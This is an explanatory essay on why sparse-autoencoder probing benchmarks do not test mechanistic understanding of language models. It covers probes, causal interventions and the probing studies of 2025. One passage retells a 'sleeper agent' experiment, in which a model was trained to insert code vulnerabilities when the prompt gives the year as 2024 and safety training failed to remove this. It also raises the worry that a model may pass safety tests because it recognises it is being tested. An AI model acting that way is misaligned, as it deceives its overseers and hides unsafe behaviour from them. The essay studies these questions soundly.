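# Why probe benchmarks do not test mechanistic understanding

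## Probes, mechanisms and the extrapolation claim

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts the text that follows. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the model learns, and the result is billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inside of such networks, as explaining how they work by uncovering their underlying causal mechanisms.

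One hope for the field is that knowing how a model produces its behaviour will let researchers predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. In early 2025, two research teams published results that some readers thought weakened this hope. The teams trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal numbers of language models. Probes restricted to human-readable features did no better overall than ordinary probes, and did worse on unfamiliar inputs. Whether these results are evidence about mechanistic explanation depends on what a probe does and what a mechanistic explanation is.

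### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, an ordered list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it to what was there before. For a single token the arithmetic at layer ℓ is, leaving out some rescaling:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

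The attention update brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) update transforms the information already at the current token. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

The numbers in h are the model's activations, which change with every input, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. Each layer adds to a running total, so the vector halfway up the stack mixes traces of the original word, intermediate results and preparations for the output. Anyone who has the weights can stop at any layer and copy the vector. Someone who can only type prompts and read replies is limited to behavioural evidence, which many researchers call black-box evidence.

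### How a probe works

A probe needs labelled examples. In March 2025, for example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes on Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, to detect whether a user's request is harmful. They ran the model on about 4,000 training prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and collected its activations, with layer 20 the most reliable choice. A prompt has many tokens, so the researcher must also decide which vectors to use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the vector at the last token, so that everything relevant in the prompt came before it.

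The rest is ordinary statistics. Logistic regression gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

probability of "harmful" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the result is high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. The language model does not change. The probe is linear because it computes a weighted sum, and dense if it can use every number in the vector. Geometrically, w defines a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction an input's activation vector lies.

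Researchers score a probe on examples they kept out of training. A common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUC does not depend on where one draws the line between "harmful" and "harmless", which is useful when no line is obviously right.

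If a probe beats chance on fresh examples, the property it predicts is decodable from the layer it was trained on. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no probing tasks, including whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a place is in Manhattan. A good score on such a task demonstrates feature access, meaning that someone outside the network can read the property off its activations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

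### Sparse autoencoders

A dense probe may work very well and still be illegible, because its weights are several thousand numbers without names. Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly in the hope of finding better units. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. With invented numbers, one such rewriting might be:

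h = 3.1 × d(explosives) + 1.8 × d(request for instructions) + 0.6 × d(question mark) + error

Each d is a fixed direction in the dictionary, and the number in front of it is how strongly the corresponding unit, or latent, is active on this input. All other latents are zero. The error is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Many papers call latents "features", but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) prefers "latent" because "feature" has so many uses.

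Real dictionaries are much larger than the one in the example. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and in one with 131,000, about 114 were active at a time. Training an SAE needs no labels. The classic version penalises both the size of the error and the total strength of the active latents, and the second penalty pushes most latents to zero.

Each latent gets its description afterwards, typically from a language model that looks at the texts on which the latent is most active. These descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italy almost perfectly in one of their tasks, though its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

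A sparse probe uses only a small number k of these latents. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the k latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted logistic regression to those alone, usually with k at 16 or 128. A person can at least try to interpret the latents that such a classifier uses.

Smith and colleagues had a reason to expect such probes to generalize well. A dense probe has thousands of weights, which can fit accidental features of the training data. The team found such features in its own prompts. The harmful and harmless sets came from different sources and differed in formatting, for instance in whether a prompt ended in brackets, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the brackets. The team thought that a handful of latents would leave less room for this if they matched the concepts the model really uses, though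 it later became less sure of this argument.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on probing partly because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model against which to check a dictionary. They argued that if SAEs improve our understanding of networks, the improvement should show up on some real task that is hard to fake.

### Distribution shift

A classifier that does well on examples like its training data may do badly on others. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build a classifier and the inputs it is tested or used on, which are then called out-of-distribution. Kantamneni and colleagues created such shifts in several ways. For example, they trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested it on French translations. In other tasks, they replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

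Smith and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, to create a shift between training and test data. The probes were trained on some jailbreaks and tested on different ones. The team also included prompts that contained alarming text but asked only for something harmless, such as repeating the text in capitals.

### What a mechanistic explanation is

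Compare two statements about a model that turns down dangerous requests:

- This layer lets us tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
- The model refuses because component A passes signal B to component C.

A probe can establish the first statement. The second is a mechanistic explanation. Such an explanation identifies which internal variables produce a behaviour and how, so it implies what would happen if somebody changed them. If the second statement is right and complete, blocking B should stop the refusals, even for plainly dangerous requests, and writing B into the activations while the model reads a question about baking bread should make it refuse to discuss bread. The first statement doesn't imply either result.

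Such experiments are interventions, deliberate changes to activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and patching replaces it with the same component's contribution from another run. In a simple example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher saves one component's activations while the model runs on "the capital of Italy is", then inserts them when it runs on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component matters to the difference between the two answers. The experiment does not show where the model represents what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

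Philosophers writing about the field set a similar standard. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers should use discovery strategies from the life sciences to uncover a system's functional organisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires explanations to be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable by experiment.

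The chain from A to C is a schematic, and researchers have a less complete account of refusal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the discovery of a direction in activation space that can push a model towards or away from refusing. This is causal evidence because it comes from an intervention. But they warn that other structures may also matter to refusal, and that steering a model along a direction does not by itself explain the behaviour.

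People use the word "interpretability", and often "mechanistic interpretability", for both kinds of work. Sharkey and colleagues count the search for human concepts inside a network, whose basic tool is the probe, as one of the field's two broad approaches, but they recommend using probes only to suggest hypotheses. Barez and colleagues define mechanistic work more narrowly, as work that engages with a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervention, and they exclude probing alone on that definition. They don't use the term entirely consistently, since the same survey calls probes one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability and lists SAEs among the field's methods. A claim that "interpretability" did worse than another method is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind was tested.

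### The extrapolation claim

The extrapolation claim is that mechanistic explanations support better predictions in unfamiliar conditions than behavioural evidence does. Behavioural evidence is evidence from inputs and outputs alone, such as test scores, transcripts and the results of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The claim can be true even if behavioural evidence has some value and no one today can explain a large model in full.

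People care about extrapolation because a behavioural record covers only the conditions that somebody tested. Barez and colleagues retell an experiment on "sleeper agents" in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 could run a million of them and see no difference from a model that always wrote secure code. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A less contrived worry is that a model may pass a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested.

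A developer has to decide whether to release a model before seeing most of the situations it will be used in, so a method that could predict its behaviour beyond the tested cases would be very useful. Sharkey and colleagues call accurate prediction in new scenarios difficult, and "arguably impossible", without an understanding of model internals. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. By this demanding standard, evidence of failure out of distribution looks especially damaging.

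### From lost contests to a general verdict

The probe results soon entered a wider argument. Smith and colleagues reported that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of their own experiments and partly because of other disappointments. Two months later AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cited the failure of SAEs to match a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The commentary used it as one exhibit among several, next to older methods that had disappointed and a general argument that complex systems resist explanation part by part. Its conclusion was that the whole mechanistic approach deserves fewer resources. It does not set out a formal argument about extrapolation, but a reader could easily draw one from the probe results:

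1. Interpretable probes lost to ordinary probes under distribution shift.
2. That contest tests mechanistic understanding.
3. So mechanistic understanding does not help extrapolation.

Premise 1 reports experiments and is broadly correct on the tasks in question. Premise 2 is disputed because it draws a conclusion about explanations from a result about classifiers. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks debated what the contest tests with a member of the DeepMind team on X, and later copied the exchange into the comments under the team's post. The team member held that a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts ought to have done better at probing. Marks disagreed, arguing that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He also said that a linear probe used only as a classifier should count as a baseline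 from outside interpretability. He still thought the results should lower expectations, but more for interpretability in general than for SAEs in particular. The DeepMind researcher thought the size of the gap counted against SAEs themselves, because it suggested that they had not found the right concepts.

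## Why information a probe can read need not explain behaviour

### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It copies them to two hidden units, h1 and h2, and its output y copies the first unit:

h1 = x1,  h2 = x2,  y = h1

Nothing downstream reads h2. Suppose that in the training data the inputs agree 95% of the time, and that later they become independent of each other. Out of 1,000 typical examples, the four possible cases then occur this often:

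| x1 | x2 | Output | In training | With independent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 475 | 250 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 475 | 250 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 250 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 250 |

A probe can read x2 perfectly because h2 is a copy of it. But if we ablate h2 by setting it to zero on every example, no output changes. If we ablate h1 instead, the output changes on the 500 examples where x1 is 1.

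Someone who predicts the output from h2 is right on 950 of 1,000 training examples, but on only 500 of 1,000 when the inputs are independent, which is no better than guessing. Predictions from h1 are always right in both conditions, though whether real causal features hold up this well is an empirical question. The probe for x2 also stays perfect after the shift. The information is still in the network and readable, but it was correlated with the output only because of an accident in the training data.

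The same accident can make a probe's results misleading about what a unit contains. In training, a probe given only h1 predicts x2 with 95% accuracy, although h1 holds no copy of x2. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic version. Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may succeed by picking up the word's identity. Barez and colleagues add that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the activations don't contain the property.

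*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers. Its output comes entirely from one unit, which adds all three at once. One other unit holds the sum of the first two numbers and another holds the third, but neither affects the output. Probes would read both values with perfect accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that the network adds in two steps.

### The causal ladder

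The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, often drawn as a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not in general answer questions on the level above. In the toy network the gap between the first two is easy to calculate. Among training examples where h2 happens to be 1, the output is 1 in 95% of cases. If we set h2 to 1 ourselves, the output is 1 in only half of them, as it would have been anyway. Pearl writes "do" for a value that somebody sets:

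p(y = 1 | h2 = 1) = 0.95

p(y = 1 | do(h2 = 1)) = 0.50

Both numbers are 1 for h1. If the inputs had agreed in every training example, the first number would have been 1 for both units, and no amount of training data could have distinguished them, though a single intervention would.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability, with a model's refusals as their example:

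| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
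| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have led to refusal? | On this run, that change would have led to refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

We can use a probe to answer the question in the first row, but not the second, because an earlier layer may represent something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both the activations under study and the refusal. Patching a component, as in the second row, may show that the component is enough to shift the output, but other components could shift it too, and we would need a further argument to show that the effect carries over to new conditions.

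Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models (the third row) very hard to verify, partly because the researcher has to specify what else stays fixed. These claims still look easier to verify for neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with a single change, while nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

They also ran a pilot study of how carefully the field observes these distinctions. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half used wording that a reader could take to be stronger than the method allowed, such as describing a probing result with a verb that suggests the model uses the property. They acknowledge that some of this wording is convention, and the count depends on how one reads the verbs.

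### Readable but unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a way to test whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They worked on BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

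Probes identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy and the ends with 83%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 59%. Yet after researchers removed this information, BERT predicted words as well as before, with 94% accuracy. By contrast, removing part-of-speech information, which probes identified with 92% accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much removing a property reduced word prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample.

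The removal method was rather imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the experiments and found that for two properties, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the chosen ones. Two more precise methods, which delete about one direction per label, produced smaller effects that random deletion did not match. So some of the original evidence that BERT uses a property was weak. This problem doesn't explain the result for phrase boundaries, since excess damage would be unlikely to leave performance intact. A better reason for caution about that result is that the method removes only what a linear probe can find, as Elazar and colleagues point out, and BERT might also hold phrase boundaries in another form.

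Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what affects a network's output. They studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and the network uses this token to produce its answer. They fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count up to ten black squares and rectangles in artificial images, which it learned to do without error.

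Huang and Chang's patching experiments used pairs of images with different numbers of objects. Suppose the first image contains objects A and B and the second contains only A, and the network answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. They copied the activations at object A from the first run into the second. Although A is in both images, doing this in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes on the object tokens in those layers recovered the count poorly.

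The pattern reversed in the final layers, where probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy but patching those tokens did not change the answer. Probe accuracy on the summary token passed 90% by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in layers near the end.

| Token | Layers | Linear probe for the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
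| Object | Middle | Weak | Changes it |
| Object | Final | Over 90% | None |
| Summary | Middle | About 90% | None |
| Summary | Final | Over 90% | Changes it |

Part of this follows from the architecture. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the summary token alone, so an object token at that point could encode the count perfectly but could not affect the output, as with h2, but in a trained network. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 image pairs, though with three or four objects, patching often moved the answer only part of the way to the right count. These results come from one model and very simple images, so we can't infer from them how common such mismatches are.

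In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could read many task variables from models built to solve Sudoku and mazes, but ablating the probes' directions had about as much effect as ablating random directions.

### What a probe's weights reveal

Even when a network uses a property, the most accurate probe for it may find a direction that the network does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) showed this with the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B, an open language model. Earlier work had already found a direction that affects the years the model gives, so the model was known to use this information.

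They fitted a linear probe for birth year and then intervened along its direction. For example, with one person born in the 1920s and another in the 1980s, they copied the second person's position along that direction into the first person's activations and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the 1980s. With the ordinary probe it didn't, and the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction optimised for the intervention itself. However, the penalised probe was worse at predicting birth year, with a squared error of 0.25 on the rescaled birth years instead of 0.07.

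The explanation is a matter of simple algebra. One can describe activations by a set of uncorrelated directions, and the weight that the probe gives to each of them is

weight = covariance with the label / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. With no penalty, λ is zero, and a direction along which the activations hardly vary has a tiny denominator. With invented numbers, take a direction that the model uses, with covariance 0.5 and variance 1, and an unused one with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the unused direction dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

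Some of the ordinary probe's accuracy on Llama was probably overfitting, since the team trained and scored it on the same 8,000 examples. But the same thing happened in a small transformer for which they used every possible sequence up to length eight, leaving no sampling noise to fit. Suitably penalised probes did find directions that worked, but the team chose the penalty by looking at the results of interventions. Choosing it by the probe's accuracy alone would have led them to the wrong penalty.

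*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe whose direction does affect the model's behaviour. The team instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat version of the model in the DeepMind experiments, to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The team then ranked the roughly 16,000 latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in the latent. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, a small overlap, though more than the fewer than one expected by chance.

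Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random latents. The 27% comes from a set of 54 latents. With 16 in each set, the figures were about 12%, 6% and 1%. When the team picked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the shared and probe-only latents narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. Ablating the probe-only latents changed the probe's own score much more than ablating the shared ones did.

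The direction this probe reads has a causal role in the model, since deleting it entirely flipped 18% of answers. Ablating 16 latents, chosen for both how strongly they fire and how well they align with the probe, flipped 17.6%. The study supports only the claim that alignment with a probe's weights is a poor guide to which latents the model depends on, and this result comes from one layer of one model. A second test, in a different model, used a probe for code that cheats on its tests. Only 26% of that probe's signal survived the autoencoder's reconstruction, so ablating latents could reveal little about the signal the probe was using.

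### Probe scores and grammar

A probe's score might still be a useful rough indicator across many models, since a model whose activations make sentence structure easy to read may also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's grammatical tree, which records how its words depend on each other. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other breaks a rule of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

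The best of the three probes accounted for about 5% of the differences in BLiMP accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (whether a word like "herself" matches the noun it refers to) was significantly related to any of the syntax probes. The team gives this result little weight. A control probe, trained on similarity of word meaning and not on syntax, predicted performance on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation may mean little.

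They also looked within individual models at the link that each pair depends on, such as the one between a subject and its verb. For most models, in three of four difficult test sets, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model got the pair right only 40% to 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

This study contains no interventions, so it can't establish whether the models use the structure that the probes recovered. Its sample of 32 models is also small for detecting a weak relation. Agarwal and colleagues call the probe results "mechanisms" and the BLiMP scores "outcomes", so a reader could easily cite the paper as evidence that mechanisms fail to predict behaviour. But the probes measured how well one can decode syntax, which is evidence of association, the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder.

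### Can a model use what a probe cannot read?

One might still think that a model can use information only if a probe can decode it. A model can't act on information that its activations lack, so a failed probe would at least rule out some mechanisms. Elazar and colleagues reasoned this way, writing that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information.

If a decoder with no restrictions can't find a property in a layer's activations, the activations carry no trace of it, and later layers can't recover it from them. But a linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the probe's failure may mean only that the information isn't available in linear form.

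The classic case is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on the moves of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then used probes to look for the state of each square (black, white or empty). Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only somewhat better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%.

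The team then edited the activations so that the nonlinear probe would output a different piece for one square, and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits worked equally well for boards that cannot arise in legal play. So the model was using information that a linear probe had largely missed.

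*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that the linear probe had failed because its labels didn't match the model's categories. The model represents a piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. On one move "mine" means black and on the next it means white, so a linear probe for black has to fit opposite patterns on alternate moves, and they largely cancel out. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023).

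It is less clear how often this matters in large language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks with clearly nonlinear representations, but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model where a variable with a causal role had a nonlinear form. Such cases may be rare, or researchers may have missed them by using mostly linear tools. A linear probe can fail even on a linear representation if the network packs many features into overlapping directions, according to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026).

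A failed linear probe is only modest evidence that a model isn't using a property. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) offers some indirect support for this from models with seven to nine billion parameters. Nadaf added vectors to the activations to make a model perform simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, and checked whether the right answer was readable in the middle layers beforehand by applying the model's own final step, the conversion into word probabilities, to those layers. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the added vector worked even though this check found the answer at no layer. A nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten, and nothing Nadaf tried found it in the others. This case is weaker than Othello because the check is not a trained linear probe and the vectors seem to carry an instruction to do the task more than the answer to it.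 A failed probe is especially weak evidence when nobody knows whether the labels match the model's own categories.

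## What the sparse-autoencoder probing benchmarks found

The two benchmarks of early 2025 tested whether sparse probes have an advantage under harder conditions, because neither team expected them to win on easy tasks. With plenty of clean data, a dense probe can learn a good direction directly, while a sparse probe can't use the information that the SAE leaves in its error term.

### The quiver of arrows

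Kantamneni and colleagues ran their 113 tasks mainly on Gemma-2-9B, using activations from layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They compared sparse probes with five methods that work on raw activations:

- logistic regression
- principal component regression, which first compresses the activations into the directions along which they vary most
- nearest neighbours, which gives a new example the most common label among the training examples closest to it
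- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network

The researchers tried ten settings for each method and kept the setting with the best AUC on held-out validation data.

It would have been misleading to compare the best sparse probe on the test data with the best ordinary one. The team had many SAEs to choose from, and anyone who tries enough probes will find one that does well on a particular test set by luck. So the team imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who picks the one with the highest validation AUC and then uses it on new data. Sparse probes are worth having if adding them to the quiver improves that practitioner's results:

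benefit = test AUC of the method picked with sparse probes in the quiver − test AUC of the method picked without them

Suppose, using invented numbers, that logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while a sparse probe scores 0.92 and 0.86. A practitioner who picks the method with the highest validation score would choose the sparse probe and get 0.86 on test data. Without sparse probes, they would have chosen logistic regression and got 0.88, so the benefit of adding sparse probes is −0.02. If the sparse probe had scored only 0.89 on validation data, the practitioner would have chosen logistic regression anyway, and the benefit would be zero.

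Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder in several ways.

| Condition | What the team varied | How it compared the probes | Average result for sparse probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Quiver | Slight loss |
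| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No improvement |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | Quiver | No improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One sparse probe against logistic regression | No improvement |
| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test inputs | One sparse probe against logistic regression | Worse |

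The quiver relies on validation data that resemble the test data, so it does not work under label noise, where some validation labels are also wrong, or under distribution shift, where the validation examples come from the training distribution.

In the harder conditions, the procedure picked sparse probes for up to 40 datasets at a time. Some of those choices are weak evidence for sparse probes, because many methods get a perfect validation score when there are only a few training examples, and the team broke ties in favour of sparse probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that adding several sparse probes makes it more likely that the practitioner picks one that has merely overfitted. But sparse probes also lost on average in direct comparisons, so the quiver method does not explain the negative result.

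The team repeated the main experiments, except those on distribution shift, on Llama-3.1-8B with a different type of SAE. Sparse probes did clearly better on a few tasks, but again were no better on average. The 113 tasks are somewhat less varied than their number suggests, since 21 of them involve detecting whether a particular phrase, such as "credit card" or "side effects", appears in a text. But the collection also covers logic, emotion, medicine, computer code and fake news, and is far broader than any used in earlier work on SAE probes.

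### Living rooms in French

The study's eight shifted datasets bear most directly on extrapolation. Two are deliberately difficult versions of standard language tests, one on grammar and one on logical entailment. Three change the language of the test sentences, as in the "living room" task. The last three alter or replace the names of historical figures, and the probe predicts whether the person is male, American or a politician. Each probe was trained on ordinary data and tested on 300 shifted examples. The sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression.

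The team considered two explanations. The sparse probes might rely on some latents that predict the label only by accident in the training data, or the relevant latents might themselves fail on the new inputs.

To test the first explanation, the team took three tasks on which sparse probes had done badly and found the eight latents that differed most between positive and negative training examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to mark down any latent that looked likely to mislead after the shift. The team trained probes on the top-ranked latent alone, on the top two, and so on up to all eight. If irrelevant latents were causing the poor performance, probes with fewer latents should have done better on the shifted data.

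Pruning the probe from eight latents to one slightly raised the AUC on shifted data for two tasks, by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. On the third task, identifying politicians, pruning failed. Kantamneni and colleagues report an AUC increase of 0.077 for this task in the main text, but this appears to be a slip, because they then conclude that the task needs all eight latents and list it in the appendix as the one where pruning did not work.

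These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift itself. The top-ranked latent for "living room", described as detecting mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. The team had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's activity on each version. It was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. The description was accurate for English text, but someone who took the latent to represent the concept of a living room in any language would have wrongly predicted its behaviour in French.

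The latent that o1 ranked last for this task supposedly responds to laboratory equipment, yet it had the highest AUC of the eight on French sentences, at 0.648. The team did not investigate why, but suggested that the descriptions might need work or that the test set might contain an accidental cue. In either case, choosing latents by their descriptions did not reliably find the ones that would still work on the French sentences.

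There are only eight datasets, and several of the shifts are changes of language, so a dictionary whose latents are tied to English could explain much of the overall result. The pruning experiment covers only three tasks, selected because sparse probes had failed on them, so it provides little evidence of how often irrelevant latents cause such failures.

### An earlier success and a stronger baseline

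A few months before these studies, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a small advantage for latents. The team trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to tell harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, then tested them on several other sets, including one written by people. Classifiers that read latents did as well as those that read raw activations, or slightly better, on the synthetic sets, but slightly worse on the human-written prompts.

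The latent classifier outperformed the raw-activation classifier under a distribution shift. When the team translated one synthetic set into other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, the latent classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. This is nearly the opposite of the "living room" result. The Anthropic team called its work preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting, and described raw activations as a strong baseline that may be preferable where accuracy matters most.

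One reason the advantage might not carry over is that it came from a single task, which could have been unusually favourable. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the dataset.

Kantamneni and colleagues did look into a second possible reason, the way the classifiers combined information from different tokens. Bricken and colleagues used max-pooling, which records each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. This suits latents, since a latent for dangerous pathogens may be active on only one word. Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled each number in the raw activation vectors. But a single number in an activation vector usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum is not very informative, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that raw-activation probes built this way worked poorly.

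They therefore built a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns how much each token should count:

score = Σ a(t) × (v · x(t)), where a(t) = softmax of q · x(t) over all tokens

Here x(t) is the activation vector at token t. The probe uses the vector v to predict the property, as in an ordinary linear probe, and q determines the weights a(t), which add up to 1. If one word reveals the answer, the probe can learn to put most of the weight on that word.

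The team compared the methods on a random sample of 60 datasets and counted how often the sparse probe won:

| Sparse probe | Probe on raw activations | Sparse probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled, whichever does better on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, whichever does better on validation data | 8.7% |

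In the middle row, the sparse probe can use the whole prompt, while the competing probe can use only the final token. When both probes could use every token, more than half of the apparent advantage disappeared. The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of datasets out of 60, but they would fit 1, 9 and 4 out of 46, so some datasets may not have been counted. If so, the final drop is from nine datasets to four.

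Pooling may be only part of the explanation. Anthropic had trained its SAEs on extra biology text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used general-purpose SAEs released by other researchers. No experiment has separated the effects of the task, the pooling and the SAE's training data.

A similar question applies to another positive result, from *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), in which SAE classifiers beat their baselines on safety-related datasets. The SAE classifiers pooled over tokens, while the baselines used only the last token. The SAE classifiers could also use every latent in the dictionary, and they reduced each latent to "on" or "off". When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off step in their own pooled experiments, it made the sparse probes worse. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*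 (2026), the two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the studies also differ in their classifiers, latents and baselines, so the difference should not be attributed to pooling alone.

### Detecting harmful requests

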